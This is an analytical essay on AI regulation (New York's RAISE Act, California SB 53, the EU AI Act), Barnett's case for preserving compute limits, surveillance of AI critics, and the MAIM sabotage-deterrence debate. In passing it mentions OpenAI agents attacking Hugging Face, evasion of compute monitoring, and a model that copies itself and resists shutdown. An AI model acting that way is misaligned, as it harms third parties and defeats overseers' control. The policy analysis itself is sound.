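Police usually need evidence of a crime before they can act. A regulator can make demands of an AI developer much earlier, even if the developer means no harm. OpenAI, for example, meant no harm when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The lightest demand is that a company identify itself to the government, and the heaviest is that it stop training a model or shut it down. American states have mostly chosen the lighter demands, while the European Union has gone somewhat further.

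### From registration to orders to stop

Registration gives officials each developer's name, address and contact person. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their developers must register if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The statute, on the New York State Senate website, requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more, which could reveal a foreign state that owns a stake through a front company.

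If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would take about 290 days. Criminal groups are therefore very unlikely to reach it. A start-up with billions in investment but no sales could reach it and still not have to register. Some academic research is exempt, and a developer that wants to stay hidden will not register.

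A duty to report incidents can reveal failures that a company knows about but would rather not disclose. New York requires reports within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and lets anyone report a suspected incident (Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026)). But a company can't report what its agents did if it hasn't noticed. The legal definitions are also open to dispute. In New York's law, a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance.

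Outside audits can catch a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it. The auditor's independence matters because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to their mortgage securities. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with this problem. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Neither text would have let officials stop a project.

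Developers that leave their model weights vulnerable to professional hackers would violate a security standard. New York requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights, but a developer can accurately describe poor protection. A stricter law could require developers to meet one of RAND's five security levels, though it would not stop them from choosing to publish their weights.

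Employees sometimes know what a company has hidden from its auditors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain whistleblowers at frontier developers. This protection helps less when the work is classified and disclosing it is a crime.

Limits on release can delay a dangerous model or keep it off the market, but the company can still use it internally. They also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Legislators sometimes ban a whole class of system. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Such a ban is easier to write for a product with one obvious purpose than for a general model that might help with a pathogen.

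A government could require developers to get a licence before starting a large training run. The developer would have to describe the planned run, its security and its tests, and then wait for approval. This could prevent a dangerous model from being created. The requirement would not cover small runs, and a developer could evade it by splitting up a large run or under-reporting its size. Officials would also have to predict a model's abilities before it was trained.

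An order to stop is meant for emergencies that the other measures failed to prevent. It works only if the company obeys or officials can enter the data centre, and it can't stop copies of the AI that are already outside the data centre.

### What the law allows in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest published powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before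 a model goes on the market, so an American company could lose its European customers and still carry on training at home.

The Commission has started by asking developers for information. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and in November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Stationing two inspectors permanently at each of ten developers would take up more than half of its staff. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's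 power to fine model providers (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law, with independent audits added. New York also requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which rules that apply at release don't cover. According to Davis Polk, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

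| Law or agreement | Status | Main demands on developers | Can officials stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines and market restrictions possible since August 2026 | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports, access for evaluators | They can keep a model off the EU market, but not ordinarily stop its training |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | No, disclosure only |
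| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Registration, published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly summaries | No, disclosure backed by fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Much as in California, plus outside audits | No known power |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | No, it is voluntary |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for some public services | They can suspend a public service |

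New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, so the maximum New York fine equals about half an hour of that spending. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, and a company may still fear the publicity more than the fine. Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering requiring "kill switches" to isolate or turn off an out-of-control model.

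No comparable federal law exists, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pass one in place of the states' separate rules. Six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump, but no court can enforce it.

China's measures clearly allow regulators to suspend services offered to the Chinese public, but they do not cover a model that a company keeps for internal research, which is the case ChinaTalk imagined. The Chinese government can also stop a company by less formal means. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin.

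### Developers beyond the law's reach

All these rules work best on firms with offices, revenue and lawyers. A court can fine OpenAI, but it can't easily fine an anonymous group that retrains an open-weight model, or a foreign laboratory with no local customers. The rules still help prevent accidents and carelessness at large companies, but they mostly don't reach people who want to cause harm.

A government may also exempt its own project. New York's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry took over the most capable model, some legal duties might no longer apply to its developer. Secrecy would also make it harder for staff to warn anyone outside.

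American oversight of nuclear weapons sites offers one partial remedy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not most of the government's weapons sites, so in 1988 Congress created a separate board to review safety there. Its members can see classified information and make public recommendations, but they can't order a site to close. A similar board for AI would need cleared staff, a right to enter facilities, and a duty to report to legislators. It would also need some power to pause work, because a government that believes it is in a race can easily ignore advice.

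### The closing window

A government that doesn't need strong powers over AI developers today might want them later, and by then they might not work. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, makes this argument in detail in *The Closing Window* (2026).

Barnett's test is whether governments could still enforce a limit on training compute if they decided that further development was too dangerous. To enforce it, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that weakened the limit. People could keep using existing models that were safe enough. Barnett describes 15 developments that could make this plan costly or impossible. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

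Hardware controls could fail in three ways. Smuggling, ordinary sales and secret stockpiles could spread chips too widely to find again. Chipmaking could spread to more factories, although Barnett thinks new chips will remain much easier to track than old ones. Chip owners could also learn to fool the monitoring by disguising forbidden training as permitted work. Barnett considers this third failure reversible because inspectors could, as a last resort, make sure the chips were switched off, though the country would then lose their economic value.

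Four other developments would weaken the limit itself. Developers might train one model across many small sites, each too small to need monitoring. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, by a factor that researchers estimate at between 3 and 60 a year. A new design could reduce it suddenly, and a model might also become more capable by working longer on each problem. The restrictions on research could also fail if scientists moved abroad or into classified programmes, or if AI systems took over the research.

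The effect of better algorithms is easy to calculate. The time until a smaller budget of C operations can do what 10²⁶ operations do today is

years = log(10²⁶ ÷ C) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

With the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a 29th of the threshold. They would catch up with it in about three years if the yearly factor is 3, and in ten months if it is 60. For a single H100 running for a year, catching up would take about eight years at the lower factor and about two at the higher. A fixed legal threshold therefore becomes less useful every year, but nobody knows how quickly.

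Barnett expects restraint to become far harder once someone has trained a dangerous model, because a few chips are enough to run it. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer deleted them all. Governments would have to monitor how people used chips as well as what they trained. If the weights leaked or the developer published them, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. The worst case is a model that can copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and notes that even these might fail.

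The other five developments are political. Businesses and voters may come to depend on AI. AI developers will grow richer and lobby harder. Rival states may refuse inspections, and leaders may be unwilling to punish violations. Agreement would be harder still if AI development spread to more countries or if the United States and China went to war.

Barnett concedes that AI computing power and chipmaking are still highly concentrated, and that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. He also concedes that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI, and that his plan matters less to governments that would settle for liability and reporting rules. Most importantly, he admits that there are no clear points of no return, and concludes from this that governments should act early.

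This conclusion is reasonable for cheap measures. Keeping the option of restraint is worthwhile if

cost of keeping it < p × l × V

where p is the chance that governments will want restraint later, l is how much waiting raises the chance that they can't achieve it, and V is the value of restraint at that point. If p is 10% and l is 30%, they should pay up to 3% of V. Barnett's proposals include reports of capabilities and chip stockpiles, whistleblower protection, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Most of these would be cheap next to what developers spend on computing. He also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. This would cost them some independence and privacy, and make them more reliant on the large cloud companies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

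The argument gives weaker support for expensive measures. If nobody can identify a point of no return, nobody can measure l either, and a call to act before it is too late would sound equally urgent every year. A government could partly avoid this problem by writing an end date into each measure, so that legislators have to look at new evidence before renewing it.

### Who watches the monitors

Governments have already failed to distinguish clearly between people who might attack AI infrastructure and people who criticise it. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, published a confidential bulletin by an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia police department. The centre's analysts had searched social media and concluded that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres. Their examples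 included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk, though they acknowledged having no specific information about planned attacks in the area. They sent the bulletin to police agencies across the country.

Police can reasonably investigate a threat of arson, but treating protest as a sign of violence is poor analysis and threatens free speech. If ten million people complain about data centres online and ten of them plan an attack, a list of everyone who complained contains one attacker per million names. Officials would have to investigate millions of innocent people or use some other standard, such as politics, to choose whom to investigate.

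Two other reports are less certain. In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people whose public activities, including demonstrations, further a foreign power's goals may have to notify the government or face prosecution. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) interprets this as aimed at opponents of AI, because President Trump had blamed China for such opposition two days earlier. The inference is plausible, but the notice did not mention any particular protests. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw's unnamed sources expect this to increase surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the designation, arguing that nearly every other critical sector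 now uses AI.

The channel those sources fear would look much like the one that Gekker and colleagues' experts want for sharing threat intelligence, but the two would differ in what people may send through them. The law could allow companies and police to exchange malware samples, attackers' server addresses and reports of specific threats, but forbid them to exchange people's names because of their opinions or lawful protest. It could also bar agencies from reusing the data for unrelated purposes, such as immigration enforcement, and set a date for deleting it.

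Inspecting a company and searching a person's messages call for different safeguards. Officials could collect figures on chips and training runs as a routine condition of doing business, since these figures reveal little about individuals. Reading someone's conversations with a chatbot should normally require a warrant from a judge, based on evidence about that person. Customer lists fall in between. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that police could not punish hotel owners for refusing to hand over guest records unless the owners first had a chance to have a neutral party review the demand. A cloud company could have the same right when officials ask who rents its chips.

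Secret courts alone are a weak check on surveillance. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents usually hears only the government's side, and it approved more than 99% of applications in its first three decades. Officials withdrew or rewrote some applications before a ruling, so that figure overstates the court's leniency. But judges approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. An AI monitoring law could require a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against each request. It could also have outside auditors check a random sample of searches and publish how many people officials monitored and how many they charged.

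Orders to stop need similar limits, because a government could use one to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. The law might let an official halt a training run immediately for, say, 14 days, but require a court's approval to extend the order. A delay of that length would be expensive for a harmless project, but the project could recover. The developer would keep its weights and data during the halt, and could claim compensation if the court found that the order had no reasonable basis.

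## Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project

A U.S. court can order a company in California to halt a training run, but it has no such power over a company in China. A government that fears a foreign AI project has to persuade the other government to stop it, or else sabotage the project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, would use the threat of sabotage to persuade the other government. If the United States and China each believed the other's threat, neither would bid for dominance, and neither would have to carry out its threat.

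### The case for the threat

Hendrycks has since restated the argument with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that if one state alone controlled superintelligence, its AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than any rival could, and might find a way to disable the rival's nuclear forces. A promise to use the technology peacefully would do little to reassure rivals. They point out that Russia would take no comfort in American assurances.

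They regard an intelligence recursion as the most plausible path to such a lead. In a recursion, AI systems do all the research on their successors, whereas today they assist human researchers. A country only slightly ahead could then quickly pull far ahead. People would supervise very little of the work and might lose control of the resulting AI, and that would threaten the leader's allies as much as its enemies. Other states would therefore have a reason to interfere whether they expected the project to succeed or to go wrong.

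Hendrycks and Khoja also think such a project would be easy to damage. It needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money that its competitors would put into better models.

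The sabotage would follow what strategists call an escalation ladder. A government starts by spying on the project. It might then covertly degrade training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and later bomb the data centres or their power supplies. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether milder attacks are enough.

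Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep threats of sabotage from leading to war. Governments would discuss red lines with each other and explain which national security interests a project threatens. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and let each other check some of what they were doing. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible, because a rival might see that as a bid for dominance.

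That last measure conflicts with other advice. Frelinger and Mueller want an American AI industry that can survive attacks, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted want sealed devices to protect model weights. A developer could perhaps guard its weights closely while leaving its power lines and cooling plants exposed, but strong network security would still make covert sabotage harder.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

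Under mutual assured destruction, a state refrains from a nuclear attack because the victim's surviving weapons would destroy it in return. That retaliation comes too late to save the victim, whereas under MAIM the saboteur acts beforehand to try to stop the dangerous AI from being built. The threat is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, although the top rungs of the ladder add punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage pre-emption, but in Mueller's terms it is prevention, because the rival may not be preparing an attack.

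In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. The victim of a missile launch can see it unmistakably and in time to respond, knows who is responsible, and can expect its own weapons to survive and work. AI development has no moment of launch, outsiders may not see it, and sabotage may fail. An advanced AI might also escape its owner's control, whereas nuclear weapons don't launch themselves. Leaders on all sides understand the nuclear situation, but few governments yet think in MAIM's terms.

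Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only needs to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions. This fairly answers the complaint that the analogy is imperfect, but whether the threat would work still depends on what the target stands to gain and lose.

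### When a state would race anyway

Suppose a government is deciding whether to try for superintelligence. It races if

(1 − d)V − dL > S

d is the chance that someone stops the project in time, V is the value of the prize, L is the loss if the project is stopped, and S is the value of holding back. A value of zero means the government is as well off as it is today. The threat deters the government when d is at least (V − S) ÷ (V + L). The figures below are illustrative.

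| Situation | V | L | S | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs little beyond the project | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Sabotage does heavy damage | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| An agreement rewards holding back | 100 | 5 | 30 | 67% |
| Heavy damage and an agreement | 100 | 100 | 30 | 35% |
| The state expects ruin unless it wins | 100 | 55 | −50 | 97% |

In the first row, saboteurs would have to succeed about 19 times in 20. A heavier loss, or an agreement that the state would forfeit by racing, makes their task much easier. In the last row, the state loses 50 by holding back because it expects a rival to dominate it. If saboteurs stopped it, the rival would still dominate it and it would lose another 5 from the attack, so L rises to 55.

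Most of the dispute over MAIM is about these quantities. The critics think d is too low or L is too small. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can raise both, and that talks can raise S.

### Losing a project or giving it up

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the simplest objection soon after the proposal appeared. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or suffers a MAIM attack, so it may as well carry on and hope it isn't stopped. In the formula, being stopped and holding back would then be worth the same, so −L would equal S. The threshold would be 100%, and any chance of not being stopped would make racing worthwhile.

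Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it continued despite early sabotage and refused to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt any state would race no matter what if it expected such a response.

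The RAND researchers had asked whether the threat would succeed, but most of this reply concerns how useful a failed threat would be. Only the stronger measures address the researchers' point directly, because they increase L, but they do so by adding punishment to denial. MIRI had already warned that MAIM would probably need threats against targets outside the AI project, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Moving from the first row of the table to the second halves the success rate a government needs, but it also requires the government to threaten something close to war.

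A better answer to the RAND objection is that MAIM does not require states to give up all their AI. A state that avoids recursion can keep its chatbots, drug research and commercial data centres, while one that is attacked might lose some of them. A state would lose as much by complying as by being attacked only if the saboteur demanded an end to the whole programme. How well this answer works depends on how narrowly governments can define what is forbidden. Abecassis observes that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. If the ban has to cover all such models, a state that complies gives up a great deal, and the RAND objection regains much of its strength.

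The value of holding back also depends on what the rival will do with its own AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive AI advantage over its adversaries. A government that was very confident of American victory and ill will would be hard to convince. In the paper's more realistic case, the government is unsure about both, and moderate reassurance might be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. Such reassurance would move a state from the last row of the table towards the first, or towards the third if it came with real benefits.

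### Time to interrupt a recursion

A state has to notice a rival's recursion and disable it before it produces a superintelligence. Abecassis, in the MIRI critique, thinks the recursion might move too fast for that. He also points out that a government that waits for a recursion to begin is acting at the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time.

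The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that spies have a 30% chance of noticing a recursion in any given month, that the government then needs a month to act, and that its attack works 80% of the time. If the recursion lasts a year, the spies have 11 months, and the chance of stopping it is

(1 − 0.7¹¹) × 0.8 ≈ 78%

That is enough to deter a state in three of the five situations in the table. If the recursion lasts three months, the chance falls to 41%, which is enough only when heavy damage is combined with an agreement. If it lasts a month, the chance is zero. Both sides are guessing about the duration, since nobody has observed a full recursion. If Arnold is right that rivals can't easily see each other's progress, the 30% may also be too high.

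An attack may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. A state is also more likely to succeed the more times it tries. If saboteurs have a 90% chance of defeating each attempt, they have only a 59% chance of defeating all of five attempts.

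Delaying a rival's project can still be valuable if the benefit comes from being ahead. A one-year delay erases a six-month lead, provided that the saboteur's own project keeps moving. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends more on this kind of benefit than on complete destruction. In the exercises, however, each side slowed the other, so sabotage may have left the gap between them about the same.

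The threat will also become harder to carry out as better algorithms and chips reduce the need for large data centres. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) therefore conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but would probably not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja claim no more than that, but their argument depends on states using the delay to agree on something better.

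Abecassis would draw the line earlier, such as at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments might need earlier lines, and expect greater openness between states to make them enforceable. An earlier line is easier to monitor, so d rises, but a state that respects it gives up more of the benefits of AI, so S falls. Suppose that a line at recursion gives d = 41% and S = 30, while a line at chips gives d = 90% and S = 10. If V = 100 and L = 5, the line at recursion fails because d would have to be at least 67%. The line at chips works because d exceeds the required 86%.

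### Small leads and the fear of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A country that fell behind might steal the leader's model weights, and it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to deter an attack. If they are right, V would be much smaller than MAIM's supporters assume, and so would the danger used to justify sabotage.

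Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a country six months ahead has 1.4 times its rival's ability. If a recursion shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead gives it 2⁶ = 64 times its rival's ability. The reply is sound if a recursion speeds up research that much and the leader keeps control of the result. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's post, who defends the original paper, agrees that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small. The commenter also counts stealing weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

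Retaliation is a more serious difficulty. The victim of sabotage might hit back, and fear of this might deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A government would carry out its threat only if

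e × G > r × R

where e is the chance that the sabotage works, G is the harm it would avert, r is the chance that the victim's response leads to war, and R is the harm from that war. If e is 50% and a war would be ten times as bad as losing the race, r has to be below 5%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. States would disrupt a project because it looked dangerous, without waiting for an attack. An owner has less reason to start a project that will probably fail, whoever sabotages it. This argument is correct about deterrence by denial, but it doesn't address retaliation by the state whose project is sabotaged.

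Anonymity would protect the saboteur from revenge, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to tell the other side that it has crossed a line. Engineers who find a ruined training run may blame a software fault, in which case their government wouldn't know it had been warned. A saboteur who wants to send a warning therefore has to give up some of the protection of anonymity.

They also cite American hints of nuclear retaliation as a success for deterrence, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that nearly the same threat would deter China from sabotaging American data centres. If the threat protects the grid, it could probably protect data centres too, especially once the government treats them as critical infrastructure. The example therefore supports deterrence in general but weakens the case for deterring AI projects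 by threatening to sabotage them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that states would strike. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, because superintelligence is still theoretical and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and his co-authors think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The threat would therefore be most credible when little time was left to carry it out.

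Better cyber defences could leave missiles as the only way to enforce the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI projects that use their own models to find and fix security flaws until hackers can't get in. A government might then fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret training run was under way inside.

### Vague red lines

A state can advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. MIRI expects it with AI, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a specific line. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation entirely on their own.

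A laboratory might approach full autonomy gradually, letting AI do 60% of its research, then 80%, then 95%, while a few engineers still approve the results. The final step might be only to stop requiring that approval. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents have arguably begun this process already. A rival would face the hard task of deciding which of these steps justified an attack, mostly without seeing them.

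Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work with imprecise lines. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and states seem unwilling to find out. Laws use words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. But a cyberattack that causes a blackout is a single event that everyone notices, and courts can settle disagreements about what was reasonable, whereas the United States and China have no such court. A vague line keeps a rival from going right up to it, but a cautious state may still be attacked for work it thought was allowed, which gives it less reason to hold back.

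Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks and inspections will make the lines clearer. Abecassis finds this reasoning circular, because a government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with ordinary espionage and move on to inspections as each side gains leverage. That is possible if spies see enough to make the first threats believable. Abecassis instead suggests threatening targets that are easier to identify, including ones unrelated to dangerous AI. He calls this approach unprecedented and says it needs more research.

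Hendrycks and Khoja answer warnings about mistaken attacks with a more general argument that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is persuasive insofar as governments would consider sabotage anyway. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* likewise treats the original paper as a forecast of what great powers will do. But Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend changing norms so that governments can more easily justify sabotaging a bid for superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney note that people currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Weakening that taboo would make mistaken attacks easier as well as justified ones.

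The RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance better than resistance to it. Which side a government agrees with will depend largely on whether it believes the danger is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the important leaders already share its premises, and that some of them may always be unaware of those premises.

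### The "suicide region"

The discussion so far has assumed that the race is worth winning. But a hurried project might also produce an AI that nobody controls, and everyone would then lose. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a very large shared disaster would not frighten the two sides out of racing.

Tan's model has two identical players competing to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the loser gets a share s of that. If the AI is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each player D. The payoffs are

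deploying first: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: sπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2s)πV exceeds I. In the table, V is 100, I is 10, π is 50% and the loser gets nothing. The last column adds an option to Tan's two.

| Cost of the catastrophe (D) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys |
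|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 0 |

Deploying first beats coming second by 40 points in every row, even where both are disastrous. Tan calls the range of prizes at which a player deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With D at 100, the region covers prizes from 20 to 120. With D at 1,000, it runs from 20 to 1,020, so a greater danger makes the region larger. Nuclear war is different in this model because a state that refrains from attacking can expect peace, so it gains more from waiting the more destructive a war would be.

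This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not, with an AI just as likely to be unsafe. If the rival instead deploys with probability k, holding back is worth −k(1 − π)D, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison between deploying and holding back. The player should then deploy first only if k is above 20% when D is 100, or above 92% when D is 1,000. A greater potential catastrophe therefore gives players more reason to hold back when they aren't sure that the other will deploy.

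Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model. As Tan describes it, both players can stably cooperate if the harm from an AI that escapes control exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because their players choose before the race begins and his are already in it. He sees his result as consistent with what happened in 2024 and 2025, when AI development accelerated as experts warned of the dangers. But governments may also have raced because they thought the danger was small.

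The race gets worse when a player thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Suppose a player gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. Deploying first then has an extra benefit of 0.2 × D, which is 20 points in the second row of the table and 200 in the third. Because this benefit grows with D, a player who fears catastrophe more would have a stronger reason to hurry.

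Tan's remedies change the payoffs so that they no longer match. In one, a developer posts a bond in advance and forfeits it if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. Only the leader pays, so the cost doesn't cancel. The bond would have to be 2D for the leader to make the same choice as a planner who cared about both players. Nobody could pay that if D is global ruin, but a smaller bond would still raise the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile. Sabotage under MAIM would have the same effect, since L falls only on the state that races.

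Another remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 45% in the example with D at 100. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from AGI, but to provoke a sprint when one gets close. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a share for the loser.

The model is simple, and Tan acknowledges several of its limits. It has two players who face equal harm and learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Governments can learn little from it about the actual chance of war or disaster. It is mainly useful for showing the danger of each side being certain that the other will race.

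Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge that certainty. They suggest that advocates of racing have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a race is more dangerous than this and that victory is worth less, so they reduce the 2 to 1 and the 4 to 3. Racing now gains nothing against a rival that holds back, but it still gains a point against a rival that races. Even a small chance that the rival races would therefore favour racing if one's own choice had no influence on the rival.

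Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's decision to race influences whether its rival races. A state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can still use deterrence and offers of cooperation. If racing would certainly bring the rival into the race, holding back is better as long as the rival's chance of racing anyway is below two-thirds. They intend their numbers as a ranking, so the exact fraction means little. Writing in 2025, they also denied that the United States and China were in a full race. If they are right, there is more room for restraint than Tan's model allows.

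### Companies, smaller states and criminals

MAIM needs a target with a large project, a government that can stop it, and something else to lose. American AI companies meet the second condition only if Washington can and will restrain them. Abecassis fears that governments may let private firms race because any interference could make the country lose its lead. Smaller states with big data centres could also face the threat, but most could do little in return, so the arrangement would no longer be mutual.

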